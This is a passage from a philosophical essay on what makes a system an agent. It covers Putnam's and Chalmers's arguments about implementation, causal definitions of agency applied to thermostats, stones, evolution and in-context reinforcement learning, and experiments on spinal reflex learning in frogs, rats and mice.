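| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10°, off | Tap | On | No tap | Off | On |
| 11°, on | No tap | On | Tap | Off | On |
| 12°, on | Tap | Off | No tap | On | Off |
| 13°, off | No tap | Off | Tap | On | Off |

The rock meets the weak condition because everything that happened to it matches the lamp. All four of the lamp's rules also appear in the record. But the rock fails the strong condition in every row. For example, if nobody had tapped it at 10 degrees, it would still have warmed to 11 degrees, and its label would have been "on", while the lamp would have stayed off.

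Other labels wouldn't help. From either state, the lamp ends up in one state after a press and in the other without one. The rock reaches the same temperature whether or not anyone taps it, so any label we give that temperature will be wrong for one of the two inputs.

This assumes that a tap leaves no trace. If each tap made a dent, we could label the rock "off" when it has an even number of dents and "on" when it has an odd number. Those labels would be right whatever anyone did, so the dented rock would meet the strong condition for the lamp's changes of state. Putnam himself accepted that we cannot assign inputs and outputs as freely as internal states, and if the output has to be light, even the dented rock does not have the lamp's policy, because it gives no light.

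### How far the reply goes

Chalmers concedes part of Putnam's argument. He proves that any object with a clock and a dial satisfies the strong conditionals for every automaton without inputs. A clock is a part that goes through a series of states whatever happens around it, and a dial is a part that stays in any state someone puts it in. Most objects probably contain both, since a mark on a rock can serve as a dial. Chalmers concludes that automata without inputs have too little structure to describe a mind.

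Putnam's argument is harder to apply to automata with inputs, but a similar trick works. If an object has a dial and keeps a separate record of every series of inputs, it implements every automaton that gives the same outputs for the same inputs. Chalmers compares a machine that always outputs zero with one that works out whether a number is prime but still always outputs zero. The first machine implements the second if it has such a record and a dial.

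Chalmers finds this hard to accept, so he turns to automata whose states have several parts. Each part must correspond to a separate region of the physical system, and the parts must respond correctly in every combination. Faking such an automaton would require each part to record the state of all the others at every step. With three parts, the records would triple in length each step, so after a hundred steps they would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times their original length, too long for any realistic object to store.

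This last difficulty matters less for identifying policies than for identifying minds. The two machines that output zero have the same policy, because they give the same output for every input. They differ in how they produce that output, which will matter when we ask whether a state inside a system represents anything.

A later defence of Putnam also doesn't apply to policies. In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) gives up the claim that every open system implements every automaton and defends a weaker one, that over a limited time every open system implements an automaton's trace, the series of states the automaton goes through on one particular run. A trace is clearly not a policy, since the thermostat in the warm room has a policy for cold weather that it may never use. Whether a mind needs more than a trace is a serious question, because it may seem odd that someone's present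 experience should depend on what their brain would have done in other circumstances.

### Many policies at once

The strong condition rules out many descriptions of a system, but it usually leaves more than one. A real thermostat might switch on at 18 degrees and off at 20, to avoid constant switching. The rule "on below 19 degrees, off above" is then false, because at 18.5 degrees the thermostat may be on or off, depending on its previous state. A rule that includes the previous state is true, and so is a more detailed rule that gives the exact curve of the strip at each temperature.

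Chalmers accepts that most systems implement several automata. An observer can choose which one to talk about, but whether the system implements it is a matter of fact. Shagrir argues that, on the available theories, the laws of nature allow a single system to implement several complex automata at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Gualtiero Piccinini's objection that any moderately complex system fits indefinitely many computational descriptions, which differ in level of detail and time step. A research project described by the John Templeton Foundation takes a similar view of agents, that some physical systems can be consistently interpreted as agents, perhaps in more than one way, and others cannot.

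Whether a policy has changed can depend on how we describe the behavior, which is a problem for the definition of an agent. Suppose a mouse used to run to the right along the wall and now runs to the right down the middle of the floor. Its policy has changed if we record its path, but not if we record only which square it heads for. Both descriptions can satisfy Chalmers's condition, so we need some other reason to choose between them.

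### A falling stone

The strong condition also admits things that nobody would call agents. If we ignore air resistance, a stone dropped from 5 metres lands after about one second, and from 20 metres after about two. This is a function from heights to times, and it holds even for heights from which nobody has dropped the stone. The stone meets Chalmers's standard very well because a law of nature guarantees its strong conditionals.

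Piccinini would not count the stone as a computer. On his mechanistic account, only a mechanism whose parts have functions can compute, and it must process its inputs by rules that could also be implemented in a different material. Such a mechanism can malfunction, as a thermostat does when its contact sticks, but a stone that hits a ledge on the way down has not malfunctioned. Applying this criterion to policies would rule out stones but not thermostats.

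But we would then have to say where the functions of the parts come from, and the usual answers are a designer's intentions or natural selection. The causal definition was supposed to let us find out by experiment whether a system acts for a purpose. If only things with purposes could have policies, we would be assuming part of what the experiment was meant to test. It seems better to allow policies that serve no purpose and use adaptation to distinguish agents from everything else.

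A weaker set of conditions is enough for that experiment:

- We have fixed a boundary and a period of time, and said which physical differences count as inputs and which as outputs, before looking for a rule that fits.
- The outputs depend reliably on the inputs, including inputs that did not occur.
- Something inside the boundary carries this dependence, so that altering it would change which outputs follow from which inputs.

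The first condition rules out labels like the rock's, which we chose after seeing what happened. The second rules out mere traces. The third ensures that the experimenter has something to intervene on. In a vacuum, nothing we do to the stone changes how long it takes to fall from a given height, so the stone does not carry the rule and has no policy for fall time. In air, its shape affects the fall time, so it does have a policy. Even in a vacuum, it has one if we take the output to be the size of the dent it makes, because that depends on its mass.

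So pipes, curtains, thermostats and reflexes still meet these conditions. Within a single trial, the policy of the mouse on the ice is just to go right, and a rock on a gentle slope has a policy in the same sense, which is to stay where it is. We could change the rock's policy by grinding it into a ball so that it rolls, but we would not expect the rock to become round because rolling had begun to lead somewhere better.

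## Whether a system adapts itself or its maker adapts it

A wall thermostat has a policy, but it cannot change that policy any more than the rock can. Suppose someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room whenever it is on. When the temperature falls below 19 degrees, the thermostat still switches the heater on. The room gets colder, so the heater stays on and keeps cooling it. The thermostat's policy stays the same even though switching the heater on now has the opposite effect.

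Kenton and colleagues therefore don't count an existing thermostat as an agent. But they point out that designers who knew about the change to the heater would probably have built a different thermostat, so they count the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent. They treat reinforcement learning the same way. In reinforcement learning, a program learns from rewards by trial and error, and most programs trained like this would follow a different policy only if someone retrained them in a different environment. So they call the training process an agent, but not, in general, the policy it produces.

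A plumber who picks a rock to block a pipe would pick a bigger one for a wider pipe, so the rock and the plumber's choosing together make an agent, although the rock was the standard example of a non-agent. Counting them as an agent is harmless, though it may seem too permissive, as long as we remember that the plumber does the adapting. The rock and the thermostat have only inherited adaptation, a fit between policy and influence that a designer, a training process or evolution produced.

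A causal graph that omits the maker's decision can make a system appear to adapt itself. In another of Kenton and colleagues' examples, a blueprint determines which thermometer a workshop builds, and the thermometer determines whether the readings are correct. If temperature were on a different scale, a designer who knew this would draw a different blueprint. In a graph with all three variables, their procedure labels the blueprint as the decision and correct readings as the utility. If the graph leaves out the blueprint, a change of scale still leads to a different thermometer, and the procedure labels the thermometer as the decision instead.

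They see no contradiction here, because the thermometer's mechanism differs between the two graphs. In the first, it is the way the workshop turns blueprints into thermometers. In the second, it is whatever determines which thermometers exist, including the designer. But someone who saw only the second graph could easily attribute the designer's choice to the thermometer.

In a weaker sense of "adaptive," a thermostat qualifies on its own, because its output depends on what it senses. *Feedback is central to agency*, an online essay, uses the word this way. It contrasts a car that follows a fixed series of turns with one that steers by its sensors, and calls the second car and the thermostat adaptive systems. This definition doesn't require the response to be useful. With the rewired heater, the thermostat still responds to the temperature, but its response makes the room colder.

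### Triggering and structuring causes

The philosopher Fred Dretske's distinction between triggering and structuring causes helps to locate the maker's contribution. Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, illustrates it with a thermostat that turns on the heater when the temperature drops below 68 degrees Fahrenheit. The drop in temperature is the triggering cause, which explains why the heater comes on now. The structuring cause is what a person did when connecting the wires, perhaps years ago, and it explains why the thermostat turns on the heater and not the washing machine. Dretske's own example, in *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior* (2004), is a computer on which moving the mouse triggers the movement of the cursor, and the hardware and programming are the structuring causes.

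The heater's effect on the room explains only why an ordinary thermostat was structured as it was. The designer wired it to turn the heater on when the room is cold because doing so would warm the room. Once the wires are in place, they stay there whether or not the heater warms the room, so the thermostat would still turn the heater on in a cold room even if the heater began to cool it.

Dretske thought that learning allows the structuring causes of an animal's behaviour to occur during its own lifetime. Suppose a brain state occurs only when food is near, and rewards make that state cause the animal to approach. On his account, the state came to control the movement because it indicated that food was near, so the animal's reasons explain its behaviour in a way that the thermostat's wiring doesn't explain what the thermostat does.

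Ludwig objects that this makes every explanation of an action a claim about the agent's past. If we became convinced that someone had existed for only five minutes, we would still explain his behaviour by his reasons, though he would have no history of learning.

The causal definition handles this case better than Dretske's account does, at least for the person. It depends on what he would do if the effects of his actions changed, and if he is otherwise like other people, he would change his behaviour, however he came to exist. But the objection works well against inherited agency. A thermostat that came together by chance in a scrapyard and matched the one on the wall part for part would switch at the same temperature and fail in the same way with a rewired heater. But it has no designer who would have built it differently, so it belongs to no larger agent.

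Therefore, nobody can find inherited adaptation by examining a thermostat, however closely, because it is a fact about the thermostat's history. To test for it, an experimenter has to include the thermostat's maker in the system and intervene before the thermostat exists.

### Evolution as the maker

Everitt compared evolution to a thermostat's designers because the spinal reflex would be different if humans had evolved in a different world. He concluded that the reflex reflects "an agentic decision by evolution" and said the same of the ant that fights for its queen.

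The comparison has a weakness, because a designer who hears about the new heater can change the drawing before anyone's room gets cold, while natural selection can respond to a change only after some animals have lived with it and left more or fewer descendants than others.

Suppose that a population contains a slow and a quick version of the withdrawal reflex, that offspring copy their parents, and that animals with the quick version leave 10 per cent more offspring. The ratio of quick to slow then grows by 10 per cent per generation. If one animal in a hundred starts with the quick version, the ratio is 1 to 99, and the two become equally common after about 48 generations. If hot surfaces then became harmless and the advantage passed to the slow version, the ratio would fall just as gradually. As with the salmon, no individual would have adapted. The quick version could not have spread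 if mutation had never produced it.

The population still meets the wording of the causal definition. Its mixture of reflexes is a kind of policy, and that mixture changes because the effects of pulling away have changed. If this is all Everitt meant by a decision, he was right. But nothing in the process compares two reflexes and picks one because of the effects it would have.

Popular culture often describes "mother nature" as choosing the best traits and discarding the worst, as Veit (2021) notes in *Samir Okasha's Philosophy*. The philosopher Samir Okasha examines this kind of language in *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018). According to Robert Wilson's review of the book, Okasha distinguishes treating the products of selection as agents from treating selection itself as one. A biologist does the first when describing a cactus's spines as its strategy for surviving among animals that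 would eat it. Okasha defends the first use, usually as an extended or metaphorical way of speaking, but argues that the second often claims too much and causes confusion.

Everitt's phrase belongs to the second use. Okasha's more technical conclusion also counts against it. He finds no theoretical justification for the general claim that natural selection maximises fitness, and thinks biologists have to show case by case that a trait is well adapted. Kenton and colleagues' correctness theorem assumes that agents make the best choices. We can't rely on selection to meet that assumption, so the theorem does not support treating selection as an agent.

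Even when evolution has clearly shaped a behaviour, it may be unclear whose goal the behaviour serves. Wilson discusses red fire ant workers, which decapitate queens of their own species that lack a gene variant the workers carry. The workers probably detect the difference by smell. One could say that the variant has the goal of eliminating its competitor and uses the workers to do it. Wilson replies that killing the queens is also something whole ants do, so we could just as well treat the ant as the agent. Okasha's test is whether an organism's traits all evolved to serve one overall goal, but Wilson thinks organisms have this unity to varying degrees, and that it rarely forces us to choose between gene and organism. So even if an ant inherits its agency from evolution, that doesn't tell us what the ant is trying to do.

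It seems best to keep the causal claim and drop the talk of decisions. The reflex fits the world because past reflexes had consequences, which can be true even if no one decided anything.

### Proper agents

In the same reply to Carey, Everitt said he was interested in "proper agents", which are agentic in themselves and don't merely inherit their agency from the evolution, design or training that made them. He thought an ant probably wouldn't quite qualify, but a human would, because people can adapt to a new environment without evolving again. He described these thoughts as half-developed.

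*Agency from a causal perspective*, which he co-wrote the following year, does without the phrase and treats adaptation as a matter of degree. MacDermott and colleagues borrow a classification from Dennett:

- Darwinian agents adapt by evolution.
- Skinnerian agents adapt by experience.
- Popperian agents adapt by planning.
- Gregorian agents adapt by learning from others.

A person who notices the cold puts on a coat, whereas a species may evolve warmer fur over many generations. One proposal is to measure how quickly a system adapts by making changes that last for different lengths of time, and how well it adapts by comparing its performance with and without the change.

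This improves on a simple division into proper and improper agents, because some systems without brains are hard to place. *Feedback is central to agency* describes a tree that grows less where something blocks its light and shifts its roots when its source of water moves. As far as anyone knows, the tree doesn't search through possible plans, but it adjusts within its own lifetime without anyone remaking it. However, the tree could also be following a single unchanging policy of growing roots towards water, so we need to know when a change in a system's behaviour counts as a change in its policy.

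### A thermostat that reverses itself

A slightly more complex thermostat illustrates the difficulty. It controls a heat pump with two settings, red and blue. Normally red warms the room by one degree every ten minutes and blue cools it by one degree. The thermostat takes a reading every ten minutes and chooses red below 19 degrees and blue above. It counts a failure whenever it chooses red and the next reading is lower, and after three failures in a row it swaps red and blue in its rule.

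One morning, with the room at 17 degrees, someone has crossed the wires, so that red cools and blue warms.

| Reading | Temperature | Failures in a row | Setting chosen | Next temperature |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 17° | 0 | Red | 16° |
| 2 | 16° | 1 | Red | 15° |
| 3 | 15° | 2 | Red | 14° |
| 4 | 14° | 3, so it swaps | Blue | 15° |
| 5 | 15° | 0 | Blue | 16° |

The room reaches 19 degrees at the ninth reading, 80 minutes after the first. It would have taken 20 minutes with the wires uncrossed, so by MacDermott and colleagues' measure, the change delayed this thermostat by an hour. An ordinary thermostat would have kept choosing red and cooling the room.

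This looks like a small case of a system adapting itself. Its rule changed from "red when cold" to "blue when cold" without anyone rebuilding it, because red had stopped warming the room.

A sceptic can reply, as with the driver who stops overtaking after a near miss, that the thermostat was following one longer rule all along. What it has stored depends on earlier readings and choices, so we can write that rule as a function of all the readings so far:

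setting at reading *t* = *F*(*T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*ₜ),

where *T*₁ is the first temperature and *F* includes the counting and the swapping. (The earlier choices needn't appear, since the rule itself determines them.) *F* was the same before anyone crossed the wires and is the same now. Any learner has such a rule, which gives probabilities instead of definite choices if the learner has some randomness in it.

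So this thermostat adapts if its policy maps only the latest reading to a setting, but not if its policy maps a whole morning's readings to one. The two thermostats still differ under the longer rule. In a room at 15 degrees, the new thermostat chooses red at the third reading and blue at the fifth because of what red did in between, while the ordinary one always chooses red. An experimenter can test for this difference by crossing the wires, waiting an hour and checking which setting each thermostat chooses in a cold room, without first agreeing with the sceptic about what "policy" means.

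A useful claim that a system adapts itself specifies a timescale. For example, one might claim that over an hour, with its parts unaltered, a particular thermostat comes to respond differently to a cold room because its settings have different effects. An ordinary thermostat doesn't do this over any period unless a designer replaces it.

This does not make it a proper agent in every respect, because its designer chose to have it swap after three failures in a row. Suppose the wires cross and uncross every 20 minutes, and the room starts at 15 degrees. Red warms the room to 17 degrees, cools it back to 15, and then warms it again. The thermostat never counts more than two failures in a row, so it never swaps, and the room never reaches 19 degrees. A designer who knew about the pattern would have built something else, so the thermostat depends on its maker to handle a regular alternation, even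 though it adapts itself to a single crossing.

The counting can also make the thermostat swap settings when nobody has touched the wires. On a freezing night with the window open, the room may get colder three times in a row even though red is still warming it, and the thermostat then swaps to the worse setting.

People are in a similar position. Evolution produced our ability to learn, which probably suits some kinds of change better than others. Everitt's contrast between adapting and inheriting therefore works best if we apply it to one kind of change at a time.

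### Networks with fixed weights

Kenton and colleagues said that a trained policy won't in general adapt because "the policy is frozen". This holds for a network whose output depends only on what it currently observes, but the claim was already too broad in 2022. Engineers usually stop changing a network's weights after training, but a network with a memory can still come to behave differently when its effects change. The reversing thermostat does this too, and its small memory is the only part of it that changes.

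An experiment from 2016 shows this. In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues trained a recurrent network, which carries a summary of earlier events from one step to the next, to play bandits like the one in Kenton and colleagues' appendix. In one version, each bandit had five arms, and each arm paid out with a fixed probability, drawn at random between 0 and 1 for every new bandit. The network had 100 pulls on each bandit, and after each pull it received its choice and the result as input. Training adjusted its weights over many bandits to increase its payouts. The researchers then gave it new bandits without changing the weights.

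Choosing arms at random yields about 50 payouts in 100 pulls. Always choosing the same arm also yields about 50 on average, because the odds are new for each set of 100 pulls. The trained network collected about 79, and the Gittins index, a method mathematicians derived for such problems, collected about 78. The network could do so much better than 50 only if its choices depended on which arms had been paying. If the researchers had swapped the odds of the best and worst arms before play began, the network would usually have ended up preferring a different arm, even though its weights would have been the same.

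Training still accounts for much of the network's success. It had exposed the network to a great many bandits with fixed odds, and the network didn't have to handle anything else. In the hardest version, with 50 arms and 500 pulls, the network did noticeably worse than the Gittins index. Training gave the network a way of learning about bandits, much as the reversing thermostat was given its rule about failures.

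Researchers now call this in-context reinforcement learning, and Moeini, Wang and colleagues reviewed the work on it in 2025 in *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning*. The agents they cover solve new tasks without changing their weights, by using a record of what they have observed and done. Three people who worked on the 2022 paper had already moved in this direction by 2023. In *Agency from a causal perspective*, MacDermott and colleagues write that language models probably belong on the highest level, Gregorian, partly because people can teach them some things in the prompt, the text the model reads before it answers.

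Most language models in use in 2025 and 2026 have fixed weights while people work with them. Suppose such a model is tidying a company's files and reads that the delete command, which used to move files to a recoverable folder, now erases them permanently. If it starts making copies before it deletes anything, it has changed what it does because its action has a different effect, and nobody has retrained it. The sceptic is right that the model is still one fixed function from text to text, just as *F* was fixed for the thermostat. But an engineer who inferred from the word "frozen" that the model would go on deleting files as before would be wrong.

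## Spinal reflexes as a test

Everitt attributed the fit between a spinal reflex and the world to evolution. A reflex can also change within one animal's life. When physiologists altered the effects of a reflex movement, the movement sometimes changed, even in animals whose brain had lost all connection to the part of the spinal cord that produces the reflex.

### The stretch reflex as a policy

When a doctor taps the tendon below a patient's kneecap, the lower leg kicks. The tap stretches the muscle at the front of the thigh, which contains small sense organs called muscle spindles. *Upper limb muscle reflexes in real and virtual environments* explains that spindles register changes in the muscle. They send a signal along a nerve fibre to the spinal cord, where the fibre connects directly to a motor neuron, a nerve cell that makes a muscle contract. This motor neuron drives the stretched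 muscle, which shortens again. In the human arm, the spinal response appears 25 to 50 milliseconds after a sudden stretch, and responses that also involve the brain follow at about 50 to 100 milliseconds.

A slow stretch of a relaxed muscle produces no reflex. The stretch has to exceed a certain speed, and according to *A Method for Quantification of Stretch Reflex Excitability During Ballistic Reaching*, this threshold is lower if the muscle is already active. A simplified version of the policy is

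contraction = *b* + *g* × (*v* − *v*₀) if *v* is greater than *v*₀, and *b* otherwise.

The input *v* is the speed of the stretch, *b* is how active the muscle already was, *v*₀ is the threshold, and *g* is the gain, which is how strongly the muscle responds to each unit of speed above the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 100 degrees per second and the gain is 0.5. A stretch at 140 degrees per second then adds 20 units of contraction. If the gain rose by a fifth, the same stretch would add 24.

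The reflex's rule covers even stretches that never happen, and something in the body implements it, so it meets the conditions for a policy that we applied to thermostats and stones. A different gain or threshold would be a different policy. But a change of policy isn't always adaptation. After a stroke, the threshold falls, partly because the motor neurons become more excitable, so the arm resists stretches it used to allow, even though the effects of resisting them haven't changed.

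The brain can also adjust the reflex from one moment to the next. *Goal-dependent tuning of muscle spindle receptors during movement preparation* describes spindles whose sensitivity depends on where a person is about to reach. We could treat this as the brain giving the reflex a new policy, or as another input to a policy the reflex already had.

### The frog without a brain

In 1853 the German physiologist Eduard Pflüger published experiments on decapitated frogs that started a dispute lasting decades. *The Curious Case of the Decapitated Frog* (Klein, 2016) describes the usual procedure. The experimenter destroys a frog's brain but leaves the spinal cord in place, hangs the frog from a hook and touches its thigh with paper dipped in acid. The frog wipes the acid away with one foot. The experimenter washes the frog, waits five minutes, amputates that foot and applies the acid again. The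 frog then typically wipes with the other foot or rubs its thigh against something nearby.

Pflüger concluded that the spinal cord produces consciousness independently of the brain. His English ally George Henry Lewes argued that choosing a means to an end shows sensation and will, and that the brainless frog makes such choices. The philosopher Rudolph Lotze replied that the frog's nervous system could have acquired these movements while the frog still had a brain. The movements would then look purposive only because they were complicated.

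The first objection to Lotze was that the frog could solve problems it had never practised. If an experimenter lays it on its back, holds one leg straight up and puts acid on that leg, the frog raises the other leg to the same odd position and wipes. In 1871 William Rutherford reported that Pflüger's frog still found another way to wipe after he had cut the cord below the medulla, the lowest part of the brain, so the brain's lower parts were not responsible either. Klein points out that physiologists soon agreed on facts like these but kept arguing about consciousness, because both sides could accept every result.

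The experiment is easier to interpret if we ask about adaptation instead. Amputating the foot changes what moving that leg achieves, and the frog responds differently, which roughly meets the causal definition. But a fixed rule could produce the same behaviour, such as wiping with the nearer foot and then trying the other if the skin still stings. Or the loss of signals from the missing foot might make the spinal cord use the other foot straight away. The usual procedure applies the acid only once, so it can't show whether the frog's policy has changed. Testing that would require applying the acid many times after the amputation and checking whether the frog's first response gradually improved.

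The odd position of the leg is also weaker evidence than Lotze's opponents supposed. Lotze could say that the frog's spinal cord has a rule that takes limb position as an input and covers positions the frog has never been in, much as a thermostat's rule covers temperatures its room has never reached.

Over a century later, Fukson, Berkinblit and Feldman (1980) found a rule of this kind in spinal frogs, whose spinal cord has no connection to the brain. When they stimulated the skin near the end of a forelimb with electricity or a chemical, the hindlimb wiped the spot. The hindlimb first moved to an intermediate posture that was the same wherever the forelimb was, then to a final posture that depended on the forelimb's position. In the final posture, every joint except the hip was fully extended. The hip's angle was correlated with the forelimb's position, but also varied from one wipe to the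 next. When they stimulated the back instead, the intermediate postures were different but the final ones followed the same pattern.

Moving the forelimb changes which hip angle will reach the irritated skin, so the influence of a given movement has changed and the frog's response changes with it. But the cord receives signals about where the forelimb is. The frog is like a mouse that sees the cheese before it chooses, and it can follow one rule throughout:

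hip angle = *h*(position of forelimb).

This result does not depend on the consequences of earlier wipes. Neither the cord nor the brain adapted during the experiment, so there is no trace of those consequences to look for. The fit between *h* and the frog's body came from evolution or, as Lotze would have said, from the frog's own earlier life. To test for adaptation, experimenters would have to change where a given hip angle puts the foot, perhaps with a splint, and check whether the wipes became more accurate with repetition.

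### Reflexes that serve the hand

People's stretch reflexes can respond to more than the stretch of one muscle. In seven experiments published in 2019, researchers at Western University in Canada asked a total of 93 people to hold a robot's handle and keep their hand on a target. In the first experiment, with 25 people, the robot always pushed the elbow the same way but bent the wrist, straightened it or left it alone. The researchers arranged the pushes so that the hand moved furthest from the target when the elbow bent least.

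The spinal response of the triceps, which straightens the elbow, was largest when the hand had moved furthest, even though the triceps had stretched least. If the reflex only resisted stretch, the response should have been largest when the elbow bent most. Changes at the wrist accounted for 81 per cent of the variation in the response, after allowing for differences between people.

In another experiment, 15 people held the handle with the thumb up in one block of trials and down in the other. Turning the arm over reverses whether bending the wrist moves the hand away from the target or towards it. The reflex also reversed, in the way that would help return the hand. The average change was 1.6 times its standard deviation for one direction of wrist movement and 2.2 times for the other. *Spinal stretch reflexes support efficient control of reaching* (Weiler, Gribble and Pruszynski, 2021) extended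 this work from holding the hand still to reaching.

When the researchers made the spindles in the relevant wrist muscles less sensitive, the reflex went back to following the elbow. So the policy for the triceps takes signals from the wrist as well as the elbow, and how it combines them depends on how the arm is turned. This may make the reflex seem to represent where the hand should be. The researchers suggest that circuits in the spinal cord combine the signals by letting some through and blocking others.

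The researchers also told 15 people either to resist the push or to let it happen. The later response, which involves the brain, changed with the instruction, but the spinal response did not. These experiments therefore show that the reflex follows a richer policy than the textbook one, but not that this policy adapts. The robot never changed the reflex's effects, so we don't need a trace of past consequences to explain the results.

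### Rewarding a reflex with food

Jonathan Wolpaw and his colleagues changed the consequences of a reflex. They used the H-reflex, which is like the stretch reflex except that an electrical pulse to the nerve replaces the stretch. The pulse excites the sensory fibres and bypasses the muscle spindles, so a change in the response can't be due to a change in the spindles.

*Operant conditioning of spinal reflexes* describes the procedure in rats. Electrodes record the activity of a calf muscle day and night as the rat moves around its cage. Whenever that activity has stayed within a set range for about two and a half seconds, a cuff around the nerve delivers a pulse. For the first ten days, the researchers only measure the reflex. For the next 50 days, some rats get a food pellet whenever the reflex is larger than a set value, and others get one whenever it is smaller. Each rat goes through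 2,000 to 6,000 trials a day, or 100,000 to 300,000 over the 50 days.

The researchers count a rat as a success if its reflex changes by at least 20 per cent in the rewarded direction. *Operant conditioning of spinal reflexes* reports that 75 to 80 per cent of rats succeed, and *The negotiated equilibrium model of spinal cord function* reports more than 80 per cent. The muscle's activity before the pulse stays the same, so the rats aren't simply tensing it. Its direct response to the pulse also stays the same, so the pulse hasn't become stronger.

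This is good evidence of adaptation, because the two groups face opposite consequences and their reflexes change in opposite directions. But *Metaplasticity and behavior* attributes the learning to the brain, which detects the relation between the reflex and the food and then changes the cord through the fibres that run down to it. When researchers cut the cord off from the brain after long training, the change survived, so part of what the rat had learned was stored below the cut. *Operant down-conditioning of the soleus H-reflex in people after stroke* (Thompson, Gill and colleagues, 2022) summarises the work on rats as showing that the brain's sensorimotor cortex and its main pathway to the cord are essential for both producing and maintaining the change. The two claims are compatible if the change can last for a while, but not indefinitely, without the connection to the brain.

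So the brain shapes the cord here much as a designer shapes a thermostat. The cord keeps a trace of past consequences, which would explain why the reflex is still larger or smaller after the cut. If we draw the boundary around the whole rat, the rat has adapted, but if we draw it around the cord, the cord has inherited its adaptation from the brain, even though both are in the same animal.

The method also works in people who keep some connection between the brain and the spinal cord. *Enhancing neurorehabilitation by targeting beneficial plasticity* reports a controlled study of 13 people with incomplete spinal injuries, in which training to reduce the H-reflex in the stiffer leg led to faster and more even walking.

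### Rats whose leg controls a shock

Testing whether the spinal cord can adapt without the brain requires cutting the connection between them before training starts. *Updating perspectives on spinal cord function* (Grau, Hudson and colleagues, 2024) reviews experiments in which the experimenter cuts a rat's spinal cord in the upper back and later places the rat in a tube with its hind legs hanging down. In the apparatus described in *Impact of Behavioral Control on the Processing of Nociceptive Stimulation*, a wire on one paw touches salt water when the leg is extended, completing a circuit that shocks a muscle that flexes the leg. The leg jerks up, which lifts the wire out of the water and stops the shock.

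A leg that jerks up at every shock has not learned anything, so the experimenters run rats in sets of three, as *Central nociceptive sensitization vs. spinal cord training* describes. The "master" rat's leg controls the shock. The "yoked" rat receives a shock whenever the master does, whatever its own leg is doing, and the third rat receives none.

| Rat | Shock during training | Leg during training | Later, when every rat's leg controls the shock |
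| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Master | When its own leg is extended | Stays up for longer and longer | Learns faster than the unshocked rat |
| Yoked | When the master's leg is extended | Jerks, but doesn't stay up longer | Fails to learn |
| Unshocked | None | No training | Learns |

The master and yoked rats receive shocks at the same moments, so shocks alone don't explain the difference. Only the master rats' shocks depend on the position of their own legs. The brain could not have sent the cord this information, because no signals pass between them.

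An earlier connection to the brain can still affect the isolated cord's ability to learn. *Sparing of Descending Axons Rescues Interneuron Plasticity in the Lumbar Cord* describes an experiment on 20 animals with a bruised cord and 11 with a severed one. The researchers waited 7 or 42 days and isolated the lower cord in all of them the day before testing. Fibres from the brain that had survived the bruising helped to preserve the cord's ability to learn. Lotze thought that the brain had taught the frog's cord its movements, but in this experiment the brain seems to have helped the cord stay able to learn.

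Some of the adaptation is outside the spinal cord. Grau and colleagues trained rats for 30 minutes, then cut the nerve to the muscle or removed the part of the cord that the learning requires. The leg stayed up in both cases, although cutting the nerve before training prevented the learning. When the researchers applied curare, which blocks the signal from nerve to muscle, the leg soon dropped. Training had apparently strengthened the junction between the nerve and the muscle. The system that adapted was therefore the lower cord together with the leg.

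Other effects must lie in the cord. Six minutes of uncontrollable shocks are enough to prevent a rat from learning the task a day later, even if the shocks were given to the other leg or the tail. A change in one leg's muscle could not explain this. Grau and colleagues suspect that the shocks leave pain circuits in the cord overexcited.

A trace of past consequences can explain the master rat's success. Suppose each shock slightly strengthens whatever raises the leg, provided the leg is in the same position each time. These small changes add up in the master rat, whose leg is always extended when the shock arrives, but not in the yoked rat, whose leg may be in any position. Grau and colleagues propose something similar. They found that the start of the shock drives the learning, not its end, and they think the learning depends on the shock always coming with the same signals about the leg's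 position.

If they are right, the cord may be responding to a pairing of position and shock rather than to the influence of its own output. One could test this by having a motor swing the leg up and down, with a shock at the bottom of each swing, so that the cord's output had no effect on the shocks. If the leg later stayed up as long as a master's, the cord would have learned without having any influence over the shocks.

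### The mice of 2024

Aya Takeoka's group at RIKEN, a Japanese research institute, published a similar experiment in mice in *Two inhibitory neuronal classes govern acquisition and recall of spinal sensorimotor adaptation* (Lavaud, Bichara and colleagues, 2024). They were looking for the nerve cells in the spinal cord that do the learning. The circuits they studied were functionally isolated from the brain (Bichara, 2024, *Two distinct inhibitory neuronal classes govern acquisition and recall*). According to *Motor learning without a brain*, an article in the online shop Galaxus' magazine, half the mice received a shock when a hind leg hung too low, and the other half received shocks unrelated to the leg's position. Within ten minutes, only the first group was keeping its legs up.

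The group used six kinds of genetically altered mice, each with a different set of spinal neurons disabled. RIKEN's *Brainless memory makes the spinal cord smarter than previously thought* reports that mice did not learn to avoid the shock if the researchers had disabled certain neurons near the top of the cord in cross-section, particularly those that express the gene *Ptf1a*. Silencing these neurons after the mice had learned made no difference. Neurons near the bottom that express another gene, *En1*, were needed to retain what the cord had learned. When the researchers silenced these the next day, the legs behaved as if there had been no training. Medical Xpress (2024) adds that unaltered mice reached the safe position faster on the second day than on the first, and that exciting the *En1* neurons increased this speed by 80 per cent.

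The mouse experiments locate a trace of past consequences more precisely than the rat experiments do. The two results are compatible, because the rats' legs stayed up without the cord for a short time after training, whereas the mice had to retain something until the next day. In both animals the adapting happened outside the brain, and a trace would explain the behaviour. Silencing a neuron can show that the leg's position depends on it, but not whether the neuron represents "hanging low brings a shock" or just makes the leg rise more readily.

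On the second day the researchers also swapped the two treatments. The mice that had learned to avoid the shock now received shocks whatever they did, but they went on holding their legs up, which is evidence of memory. Letting the leg hang would not have prevented the shocks either, so continuing to lift it does not show a failure to adapt.

### Whose act is a reflex?

Even if the cord adapts, we may not want to say that the rat lifts its leg. Klein quotes the mathematician William Clifford's summary of how Victorian reflex theorists saw a blink: "it is not you who wink your eye, but your body that does it."

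The philosopher Harry Frankfurt drew a related distinction in *The Problem of Action* (1978). A person's pupils widen when the light fades, and this serves a purpose, but the person doesn't widen them. A mechanism inside the person guides the movement, whereas in an action the person guides it. Tyler Burge, in *Primitive Agency and Natural Norms* (2009), extends agency to much simpler animals but similarly requires that the behaviour belong to the whole organism, not just to one of its parts.

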